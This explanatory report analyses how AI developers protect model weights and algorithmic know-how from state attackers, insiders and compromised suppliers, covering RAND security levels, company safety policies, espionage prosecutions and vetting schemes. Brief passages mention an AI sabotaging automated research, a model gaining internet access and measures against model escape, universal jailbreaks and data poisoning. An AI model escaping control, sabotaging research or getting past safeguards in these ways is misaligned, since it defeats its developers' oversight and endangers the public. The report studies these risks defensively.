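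Researchers would also work more slowly. Programmers usually try a few lines of code, look at the result and adjust them. The draft bans this inside the enclaves, because every change must be tested and signed first. To limit the slowdown, it allows people and AI models to run experiments in confined parts of the outer network, where code does not need full human review.

Training may lose the most flexibility. Under the draft, enclaves at different sites cannot connect directly, and any transfer above the cap must go on encrypted disks. At 10 KB per second, less than one gigabyte a day could leave an enclave over the network, while sites training a two-terabyte model together may need to exchange updates about as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites may be infeasible. They offer a speculative alternative in which sites exchange updates by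 disk once a day.

A stricter design would put everyone in the same place. Thiergart argued in 2025 that AI companies could not persuade their leading engineers to move to data centres in the desert, and that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Companies could avoid the first problem by extending the outer network to city offices. But Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

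The isolated network also has to let in the text, code and other material that models need, and a state could hide something harmful in it. Under the draft, all incoming data stays in a separate area until automated systems have screened it and people have reviewed anything suspicious. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The design is therefore much stronger against theft than against sabotage through poisoned data.

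The draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve a facility as meeting the standard. It lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

### Secure inference data centres

Two years after judging SL5 impossible for the time being, RAND published *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026), a design for SL5 buildings that it believes developers can start on now. The buildings would only run finished models (inference), not train new ones.

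The design divides the computers into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that physically allow data to pass in only one direction. Requests can enter through one diode and answers can leave through another. An attacker who sends something harmful through the first diode cannot get a reply back the same way. Engineers would also use formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about how a system behaves, to check the rules the parts use to communicate.

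Proofs of this kind are feasible only if the system is small and rarely changes, so the researchers limit each component to what its purpose requires. The resulting system has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A developer that updates its models and software every few weeks would find it hard to work within these limits. RAND therefore recommends the buildings for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

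RAND says these facilities can be built today with proven technologies. The 2024 study addressed the harder task of securing companies that train models, do research on them and serve the public. The new claim is also based on a design, and the researchers recommend detailed engineering and prototypes as the next step.

Even a finished secure building would protect only the copy of the model inside it. Developers would still have to train the model elsewhere and move it in, so a state could steal the weights from the training site instead.

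## Which attackers the companies' policies and the rules cover

RAND's security levels are voluntary, and each AI developer decides which attackers it will try to stop. Some publish that decision in their safety policies. Anthropic has specified in unusual detail which attackers it excludes, and it has revised its promises about them several times.

### Anthropic's list of May 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Once a model passed certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights to the ASL-3 standard.

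| | Covered by ASL-3 | Excluded from ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| States | Programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods of attack or through a compromised insider |
| Other outsiders | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams | About ten groups that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days |
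| Insiders | Employees with no access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and anyone a state has compromised |

ASL-3 therefore covers some attacks by states. If a government's hackers send the same deceptive email to thousands of companies, Anthropic's defences should stop them. But the standard does not cover a government team assigned to steal Claude, which is probably how a state that wanted the model would try to get it.

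A state-tolerated company counts as a corporate espionage team, which ASL-3 covers, if it uses its own money and staff. With enough help from its government, it could become one of the ten or so groups that ASL-3 excludes. Anthropic might not find out which kind of attacker it was facing until after the theft.

ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but cover different attackers. An SL3 system should withstand an employee who works with the weights and decides to steal them. ASL-3 excludes that employee from the attackers a company must stop, so a company could meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3.

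Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because it expected its tests to confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". The weapons threshold that triggered ASL-3 covered help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. A state weapons programme already employs experts and would gain little from help at that level. Anthropic based the exclusion on how much the model would help these attackers do harm, rather than on how likely they were to steal it.

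Before May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it covered. Version 2.2 widened that exclusion. Anthropic explains in the change log of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that its weapons scenario involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. Its scenario for automated AI research involved sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

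This explanation is reasonable about which event is likelier, but it leaves out how long each would last. A developer can patch a jailbreak after discovering it. If a thief published the weights, many people would permanently have a model without safeguards.

### How protection against states became a recommendation

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least the ASL-4 standard, which would protect its weights against "state-level adversaries". Anthropic had not yet written that standard. The policy also said that if the company could not secure a model to the lower ASL-3 standard, even with interim measures, it would delete the weights.

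In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this system. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and protection against states is now among the recommendations. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help well-resourced teams develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate research in fields such as AI. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally.

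Anthropic's own plan for models that automate research includes ambitious projects to find ways to resist "the world's best-resourced attackers". It also includes keeping complete logs of AI development and using AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders. By April 2026, Anthropic had launched the research projects and set more detailed goals for them (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could carry out all of this research and monitoring and still be unable to stop a state.

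Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026, changed the definition of automated research and the rules for publishing and reviewing risk reports, but kept SL4 as a recommendation.

The recommendation can still bind Anthropic in some circumstances. If the company develops a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed those safeguards. But if several companies are close together and some are careless, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to adopt a rival's better safeguards when they cost about the same or less.

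SL4 may also be too low for Anthropic's goal. For models that automate research, Anthropic recommends that no group, "including those backed by top-tier states", should become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. But SL4 is not designed to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and a state might mount such an operation to steal a model that can automate AI research.

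Anthropic would set the level of security according to the strongest plausible attackers that are not bound by a credible safety regime, so members of such a regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their model weights. This could work between companies that inspectors visit regularly. Applying it to governments would be riskier, because an agreement on AI safety does not remove a government's reasons to spy.

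### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

Under the new policy, Anthropic regularly publishes an assessment of the risks from its models. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, summarises the report's appendix on weight security. Anthropic's protections were still at ASL-3, which is designed to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-days. Anthropic wrote that no leading AI developer, itself included, could currently withstand such attackers.

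Anthropic has an interest in saying that its rivals are no better protected, and it cannot inspect their systems. Its statement about its own security is stronger evidence, because the company gains nothing by understating its defences.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder, for three reasons. It is adding computers from several providers, whose security varies. AI models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers. And as Anthropic closes other ways of extracting a model's abilities, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

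A company that wants to copy Claude's abilities can try to distil them from its answers, which is much easier than breaking into a data centre. Anthropic makes distillation harder by checking its customers more strictly and shortening some of the text that Claude produces while working. This may be enough to stop a cost-sensitive attacker, but one with a government's resources may try to steal the model's weights instead. Better monitoring of users can therefore increase the need for weight security, though developers usually discuss the two separately.

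The appendix describes ten security controls, including limits on outgoing data, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for the most privileged accounts. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version and did not say which six. It has good reason not to publish a list of weaknesses, but the redactions prevent outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

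Even attackers with modest means sometimes get further than a company intends. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained a key to several models. The key gave access to one of them, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed any weights. The contractors could use the models but not copy them, so ASL-3's protection of the weights held.

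The most serious gap concerns hacking. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model was meaningfully better at offensive cyber tasks than earlier models, and it limited access to invited organisations. It then released Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader classifiers to block dangerous requests. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would not get the classifiers, so they would have Mythos 5 without the restrictions that made Anthropic willing to release it.

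Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for offensive cyber capability, so that capability does not trigger a requirement for stronger security. The 2025 reasoning also applies less well to hacking than to weapons, because a state may already have the experts that a basic weapons model would replace, while an intelligence service gains a great deal if it can run far more operations with the same staff.

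In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for publishing so much but objected to its security. Anthropic had disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that it did not plan to release. Thezvi thought the theft of this model would be "extremely bad", yet Anthropic was still taking only ASL-3 precautions.

### Other developers' policies

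The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security at about RAND's SL2 for models that could give substantial help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. SL2 is not designed to stop organised criminals, so for biological weapons this recommendation was less demanding than Anthropic's ASL-3. Google DeepMind also wrote that whether it followed the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Anthropic made much the same reservation a year later.

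OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* describes types of security control instead of specifying which attackers it does and doesn't cover. A model with "High" capability needs security that meets a matching standard. If a model reached the "Critical" level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework therefore doesn't explicitly exclude states, but this approach also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI has failed when a state breaches its security.

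OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November 2026 that it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It adopted these measures after one of its models gained limited internet access, and they are designed mainly to keep a model from escaping. Disconnecting training from the internet also removes some routes a thief could use, but it does little to stop an employee or a supplier with physical access.

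Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, if a model reached the highest risk level, Meta would stop development, restrict access to a small number of experts and protect the model against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Few companies would find it commercially practicable to protect a model against a determined state, because that could mean isolating the model from customers.

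xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, excludes states most clearly. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 described the company's security as sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, but made no such claim about states.

Some leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish the weights of major models. Anyone can download these models, so their theft is no longer a concern, but the companies still have unreleased models and research to protect.

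### Reviews that placed two companies near SL3

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that both companies were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both companies below SL3.

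The difference is small on a five-point scale, but it matters because a system below SL3 might not withstand a criminal syndicate, which is among the attackers Anthropic says it covers. But a rating just below SL3 would not prove that Anthropic had missed its own standard, because SL3 also requires protection against employees whom ASL-3 excludes.

Anthropic objected that the assessors had no internal access, which is a serious limitation for a rating on RAND's scale. An outsider can look for exposed systems and known flaws, but cannot easily check how many employees can copy the weights or whether two people really approve each change to sensitive code. The assessors may have missed good protections as well as weaknesses that only an insider would see.

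The objection matters most for whether Anthropic falls just short of SL3, and much less for the finding about states, because Anthropic had already written in August that it could not withstand the most capable states.

### What the European and American rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security must set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers their measures should stop. The goal must cover insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the company expects.

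The code does not name states, so each company decides whether it expects them to attack. A leading developer would find it hard to argue that it expects no such attacks, especially after writing publicly about state attackers. But the code lets a company consider its models' capabilities when it sets its security goal, and Anthropic used a similar argument to exclude states from ASL-3.

The code is stricter about insiders, because every goal must include them. The only insiders ASL-3 covers are employees without access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic has signed the code, so European regulators could reasonably ask whether ASL-3's coverage is enough. OpenAI and Google have also signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

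The main new measure in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that President Trump and AI companies signed in September 2026. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

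Auditors hired by the companies could get the internal access that the assessors in the *Financial Times* account reportedly lacked. But an auditor normally checks whether a company meets a given standard, not whether the standard is high enough. If the minimum standards leave out targeted attacks by states, a company could pass its audit without becoming any harder for an intelligence service to steal from. Under the timetable, companies will also have auditors a month before they have the standards, so the first audits may begin with the companies' own definitions of adequate security.

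### Whether one company should pay to stop states

Anthropic defends its narrower promises by saying that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused to build strong safeguards while others kept developing AI, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The careful company could also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

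For theft, the argument depends on how many companies have a model worth stealing. Suppose three companies have equally good models, and a state has an independent 50 per cent chance of stealing each one. Now suppose strong security reduces that chance to 5 per cent.

| Who has strong security | Chance that the state steals at least one model |
|---|---|
| None of the three companies | 87.5% |
| One company | 76% |
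| All three companies | 14% |

A company that acts alone pays the full cost of its security but reduces the state's overall chance of success by only about 11 percentage points. If no other company has such a model, the same spending reduces that chance from 50 to 5 per cent. The leading company therefore has the weakest case for waiting until others act. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead reflects this, but the promise applies only once a model can automate AI research. Model 2 could not yet do so, although thezvi thought it was probably the best model in the world.

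In 2025 Anthropic estimated that ASL-3 alone would require 5 to 10 per cent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli report on the reviews, noted that stronger security could cost the two companies heavily.

Critics of this narrow scope say a standard that stops everyone except targeted state programmes leaves out the attackers most likely to steal a leading model. They argue that states have the strongest reason to try, need no buyer and have little fear of prosecution.

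The reply is convincing about motive, but protection against weaker attackers still has value. There are many more of them, and a criminal who stole a model could sell it to a government that would not have risked stealing it. But a company cannot reasonably present ASL-3 as evidence that its models are safe from theft in general.

If a single company should not have to pay for protection against states, someone else must share the cost or make all its competitors pay too. Anthropic favours having outside bodies, probably backed by regulation, judge the safety arguments of every leading developer. According to Mehta, experts responding to the security reviews called for more government oversight and more investment. Governments have a direct reason to contribute, because much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public, and because their intelligence services know more than any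 company about what other states can do.

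## Insiders recruited, placed or coerced by a state

Most companies rely on the threat of punishment to stop insiders. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, computers log what they do, and anyone who steals can expect dismissal and perhaps prison. The US standards agency NIST also advises security teams to watch for trouble at work, citing evidence that lasting discontent and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce this guidance in their draft SL5 standard.

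These methods suit an employee who acts out of anger or greed and has nobody to protect them. A state can offer that person a larger bribe and protection afterward. Suppose an engineer would want $10 million to make up for dismissal and prison, and sees a 50 per cent chance of getting caught. The engineer would then turn down any bribe below the expected loss of $5 million. A criminal syndicate (OC3) can't pay that much because it has at most $1 million for its whole operation, but a standard state operation (OC4) has up to $10 million. If the state also offers a safe home and a comparable job, getting caught might cost the engineer only $1 million, which would lower the necessary bribe to $0.5 million.

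A state may not have to pay an insider. If it threatens relatives who live on its territory, even a contented employee may give in. Someone a state placed in a job years earlier may have an excellent record and no grievance for a security team to notice.

The best-documented cases come from American courts, which try people who steal from American companies but not people whom American or allied agencies recruit abroad. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how often each government uses insiders.

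### Linwei Ding and Google's AI secrets

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the US Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files over almost a year, starting in May 2022. They included details of Google's AI chips and of the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Less than a month after the copying began, the head of a Chinese start-up emailed him about its offer of a job at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding later founded his own company in China. He didn't tell Google about the job offer or his company.

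Google took the usual precautions of letting only staff who worked on the subject open the files and having software and analysts check employees' activity for signs of theft. But it didn't discover the first year of copying until 29 December 2023, 19 months after the copying began.

Google nearly discovered the larger, earlier copying three weeks before, when it detected a smaller, later batch and questioned Ding. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and he kept his access to the network. Google searched its own records of his earlier activity only after learning that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. Investigators found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

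In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The judge wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported a sentence of one year minus one day and nearly $190,000 in restitution.

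The Ding case shows how little skill a long theft can require, though it is not a proven example of state recruitment. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called Ding's efforts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding gave himself away by publicly looking for investors, which an intelligence service's recruit would not need to do.

The punishment for this kind of theft is also hard to predict. Each theft count against Ding carried up to ten years. Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a company in southern California, pleaded guilty to one count of the same offence and received 46 months, according to the Justice Department. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company, and the secrets he stole included technology for detecting nuclear missile launches. This offence doesn't require proof of a link to a foreign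 government, so his conviction doesn't establish one.

### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea has placed workers in foreign companies on a large scale. From about 2021 to October 2024, one group used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at over 100 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. Accomplices in the United States made the workers appear to live there. The scheme earned the North Korean government more than $5 million.

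Most of the money came from wages, but the workers also gained access to source code and other sensitive data. Over about ten weeks in early 2024, one participant took export-controlled technical data from a Californian defence contractor that develops AI equipment. The scheme had run for about three years when federal agents searched eight sites in October 2024 and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. The department did not say what had first alerted investigators.

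An ordinary insider programme would struggle with such workers. They want to keep earning, so they have good reason to do the job well and get along with colleagues. The threat of dismissal does little to deter them, because they can apply elsewhere under another name.

The North Korean workers' helpers face most of the risk of prison. Two Americans received sentences of nine years and of seven years and eight months, while eight other defendants remain at large. In separate cases, the Justice Department announced 18-month sentences for two more Americans who had hosted laptops, the seventh and eighth such helpers sentenced in five months. Prosecutions can make accomplices harder to find, which raises North Korea's costs, but they rarely reach the workers or the officials who benefit.

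Those prosecutions have not ended the attempts. Amazon has flagged nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Koreans to get jobs there, roughly double its tally a year earlier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives*). Applicants now use AI to make false work histories harder to spot. The count covers only the attempts Amazon noticed, and part of the increase may come from better detection. In October 2026, South Korean police disclosed their first case of a suspected North Korean using a false identity to get a job at a South Korean company. The company had hired the worker in 2025 (Park, 2026, *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*).

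These cases show that even a poor state can place many people cheaply. They are weaker evidence that it could place someone close to a leading model's weights. If a company met its candidates in person and checked their past work, the state would have to find an expert with a genuine career, which takes years.

### Contractors who misused Anthropic's models

The contractors who obtained a key to several Anthropic models in 2026 worked for outside firms that label data. In its account, Anthropic does not link them to any state. Anthropic learned of the misuse in April from an outside tip, after the access had been open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

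Roughly 50,000 people had used Anthropic's platforms for human feedback, and outside firms had vetted them. Anthropic wrote that many of these firms could not have screened out even the least capable attackers in its weapons scenarios. It also thought such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them before April 2026. For eleven months, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the feedback platforms, and the system did not record suspicious conversations for review. When Anthropic later examined the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse.

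A state could therefore have gained unfiltered use of the models by placing someone in a fairly junior job at a supplier. The incident is much weaker evidence about theft of the weights, which the contractors never reached. The outside tip alerted the company to misuse that its own monitoring had missed, as outside information also did in the Ding case.

### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

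The number of people a company must guard against depends partly on how it defines an insider. The "sophisticated insiders" whom ASL-3 excludes are people who have, or can request, access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic runs its models on machines in other companies' data centres, and critics have asked whether those companies' staff count as insiders.

Data-centre executives at Amazon, Google and Microsoft can reach machines that process Anthropic's model weights. Unless the policy's exclusion for insiders covers these executives, Anthropic has promised to protect the weights against them. An exclusion that broad would apply to many people outside Anthropic, including some at competitors. One critic argued publicly that the promise does cover the executives, doubted that Anthropic could keep it, and concluded that the company was probably breaking its own policy.

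An Anthropic representative replied that the term referred to people with authorised access to the weights. The representative said that most of them work at Anthropic, and that it was unlikely that thousands of people at partner companies had such access. Under this reading, ASL-3 covers a partner's employee who has physical access to the machines but no permission to access the weights. The representative had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but did not know every detail of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls, or why the policy used the broader wording.

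Another defender of the cloud companies pointed out that standing next to a server does not let anyone read its data. Amazon designed its servers so that none of its staff can access customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in that design. The critic answered that a moderately skilled team with unlimited physical access could still defeat the hardware in most data centres. The critic eventually estimated that hundreds of outsiders, or perhaps only tens, had the motive and opportunity.

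The narrower reading fits the policy's purpose better, but a security promise should not depend on an explanation given later in an online discussion. Even at the lowest estimate, an intelligence service would have dozens of people to approach, and some may live in countries where it can pressure them or their families.

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

Ding took know-how rather than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the most valuable know-how "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. From 2012 to 2023, such progress halved about every eight months the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance. Stealing an idea that halves it once therefore gives the thief about eight months of average progress.

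Weights are large files that a company can keep in a few places. A training method may exist as code, as an internal document and in the memory of everyone who worked on it, so protecting the code leaves two other ways to get it. Many employees also have to know a technique to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an idea's value and how hard it is to steal. Experts at their workshop thought the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was simple enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call.

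Their list of 44 attack methods therefore extends well beyond hacking, to human intelligence and employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or a party. The 20 experts they consulted rated each method only as feasible or not, so the finding that human methods are feasible for every category of attacker doesn't mean that an amateur would succeed as often as an intelligence service.

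States can also make better use of what they steal. Stolen weights work immediately, but a stolen insight is useful only to someone with enough computers, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal group would probably have to find a buyer for the insight, while a state with its own AI industry could pass it to a domestic company, which could use it in every later model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds a formal system for classifying information and a programme against insider threats. The fourth and fifth, which are meant to protect against state attackers, could require isolated buildings, vetting to government standards, and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

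The main principle at every level above the first is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know the whole of anything important. It limits what one recruit can reveal but slows research, because researchers often make progress by discussing unfinished work with other teams. A company may protect its weights against states and its ideas only against ordinary criminals. A state that can't get the weights then has a good reason to recruit someone who knows how to make them.

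### Vetting tiers and the two-person rule

Thiergart and colleagues propose sorting every job into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Each level includes the obligations of the levels below it.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | New obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form, periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality and consent to monitoring |
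| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees | Two-person approval and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for custodians of the weights and restrictions after leaving |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected rooms without an escort, and at least one of them must help approve any operation on the weights. Because nobody may be in those rooms alone, a state would need two recruits, or one recruit and a colleague who doesn't check properly.

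NIST suggests rotating these duties so that pairs have less time to start colluding. Rotation is less useful against a state that has already recruited two people. Suppose two of a company's 20 custodians work for the same state, and the company picks a pair at random each day. The chance that the two recruits are on duty together is 1 in 190 on any given day, but the chance that this happens at least once in 250 working days is about 73 per cent. If the company instead assigned fixed pairs at random, the chance that the recruits would be paired is about 5 per cent, though each pair would have longer to become too trusting. A company that rotates its custodians therefore depends heavily on vetting to keep the number of recruits below two.

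Thiergart and colleagues call their system the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation" of a government clearance, but they doubt it is enough. The background form imitates the one US officials fill in, but a company can check the answers only against sources it may lawfully use. It cannot search intelligence files for a candidate's contacts. A candidate a state has prepared for years may also have nothing suspicious in any record.

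Rescreening takes place every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Ding's first period of copying lasted less than 12 months, so it could have fallen between two screenings even at the highest level. Continuous monitoring would have been more likely to catch it, provided someone followed up on what was recorded.

The draft suggests that companies may need help from government, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. This help would let them use records they cannot see now. It would also give one government more influence over who works at an AI company, so it would be a poor defence if that government wanted the weights.

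### The costs to privacy, hiring and foreign-born staff

Close monitoring affects many honest people. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, two of whom work for a foreign state. A check that catches 90 per cent of recruits and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 50 innocent people and at most two recruits, and the company would have to investigate them all. NIST warns that using personnel records for this purpose could raise serious privacy concerns and recommends involving lawyers.

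The obligations may also put off candidates who could work elsewhere without reporting friendships, announcing trips or accepting limits on their next job. AI companies compete for a small number of specialists, so a company that applies the strictest rules widely could lose people it needs. Applying those rules only to the few people with access to model weights would limit the losses, but protecting research ideas this way is harder because many researchers use them.

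Foreign-born staff bear more of the burden because they are more likely to have relatives and friends abroad. Past American prosecutions give them some reason to fear unfair suspicion. In 2021 a judge acquitted Anming Hu, a former University of Tennessee researcher, of fraud in the first trial of a crackdown on academics with ties to China. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* (2021) reports that the judge thought confusing rules had caught Hu out. In April 2025 Judge Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the Ding case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Law360 reported in June 2026 that he nevertheless upheld the theft convictions and rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

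Suspicion can also weaken security by discouraging employees from reporting threats. Employees with family in another country are among the easiest for its government to threaten, so a company needs them to report any pressure early. But under the draft standard, companies should take protective measures, such as suspending access, when signs of risk appear, and an employee who expects a report to end their career may say nothing. A company could reduce that fear by promising anyone who comes forward continued pay and other work while it investigates.

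## Suppliers, chips and sites that a state can reach

An AI developer can vet its own staff, but it also depends on thousands of people at the companies that make its chips, run its data centres and write its software. It cannot check most of their work, so it relies on those companies' interest in keeping their customers.

Suppose a supplier expects $1 billion in future earnings from its customers and would lose all of it if they discovered it had sold them tampered goods. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $100 million, so the supplier should refuse any smaller bribe. That sum is far beyond the budget of a criminal syndicate or a standard state operation (OC4), but a top-priority state operation (OC5) could pay it.

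A government often has cheaper ways to compromise a supplier. It can order a supplier on its own territory to cooperate, and the supplier must then weigh losing customers against losing its licence or having its managers arrested. It can also buy the supplier. In 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, and read many of its customers' messages for decades, the *Washington Post* reported in 2020. At SL4, RAND asks AI developers to vet their own investors. A government's hackers can also break into the supplier and tamper with its goods without its knowledge, so it has no chance to refuse.

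### Attackers who create flaws

The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a study for the Pentagon, sorts attackers into six tiers. Those in Tiers I and II mostly use publicly known flaws, while those in Tiers III and IV can discover new ones. States in Tiers V and VI can spend billions of dollars and many years creating flaws in otherwise well-protected products. They may alter a product during its design, manufacture or delivery. Tier VI states combine this with spies, bribery and blackmail, and can run many such operations at once. The board named the United States, China and Russia as examples of the few countries able to create such flaws.

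Companies usually defend themselves by fixing known flaws quickly and searching for unknown ones. This works less well against a planted flaw, because its creator can disguise it and knows about it from the start. Ordinary security still helps, since the most capable states usually try simple methods first to avoid exposing their best ones.

The board's example is a Soviet intelligence operation, begun in the late 1970s, that altered 16 IBM typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad so that they transmitted every keystroke. The United States found out only because another country's intelligence service tipped it off. IBM's interest in keeping its customers did not protect the embassy, because IBM had done nothing wrong.

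The best-known software case came in 2020, when hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid malicious code in updates to a network management program from the Texas company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, which carried the company's genuine digital signature. According to the US government, the hackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1 per cent of the customers they could have reached. Russia denied involvement. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation only after the hackers had broken into its own network.

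SolarWinds survived its breach, and a private equity firm bought it in 2025 for about $4.4 billion. Customers may forgive a supplier that was itself a victim, so suppliers may have less incentive to invest in security than buyers assume.

### The chain behind a leading model

The table lists typical suppliers of an American AI developer and the governments best placed to put pressure on them.

| Link | Typical suppliers | Who could exert pressure |
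|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | The United States |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan; also China, which claims the island, and the United States, which helps to defend it |
| Firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine | Chip and server makers | Governments where these companies keep their signing keys |
| Servers | Foxconn, Quanta | Taiwan, and countries with factories, such as China and Mexico |
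| Power and cooling equipment | Schneider Electric, Vertiv, Chinese battery makers | France, the United States, China |
| Cloud operation | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | The United States, and any country that hosts a data centre |
| Open-source code | The communities behind Linux and PyTorch | Any state that can get a contributor accepted |

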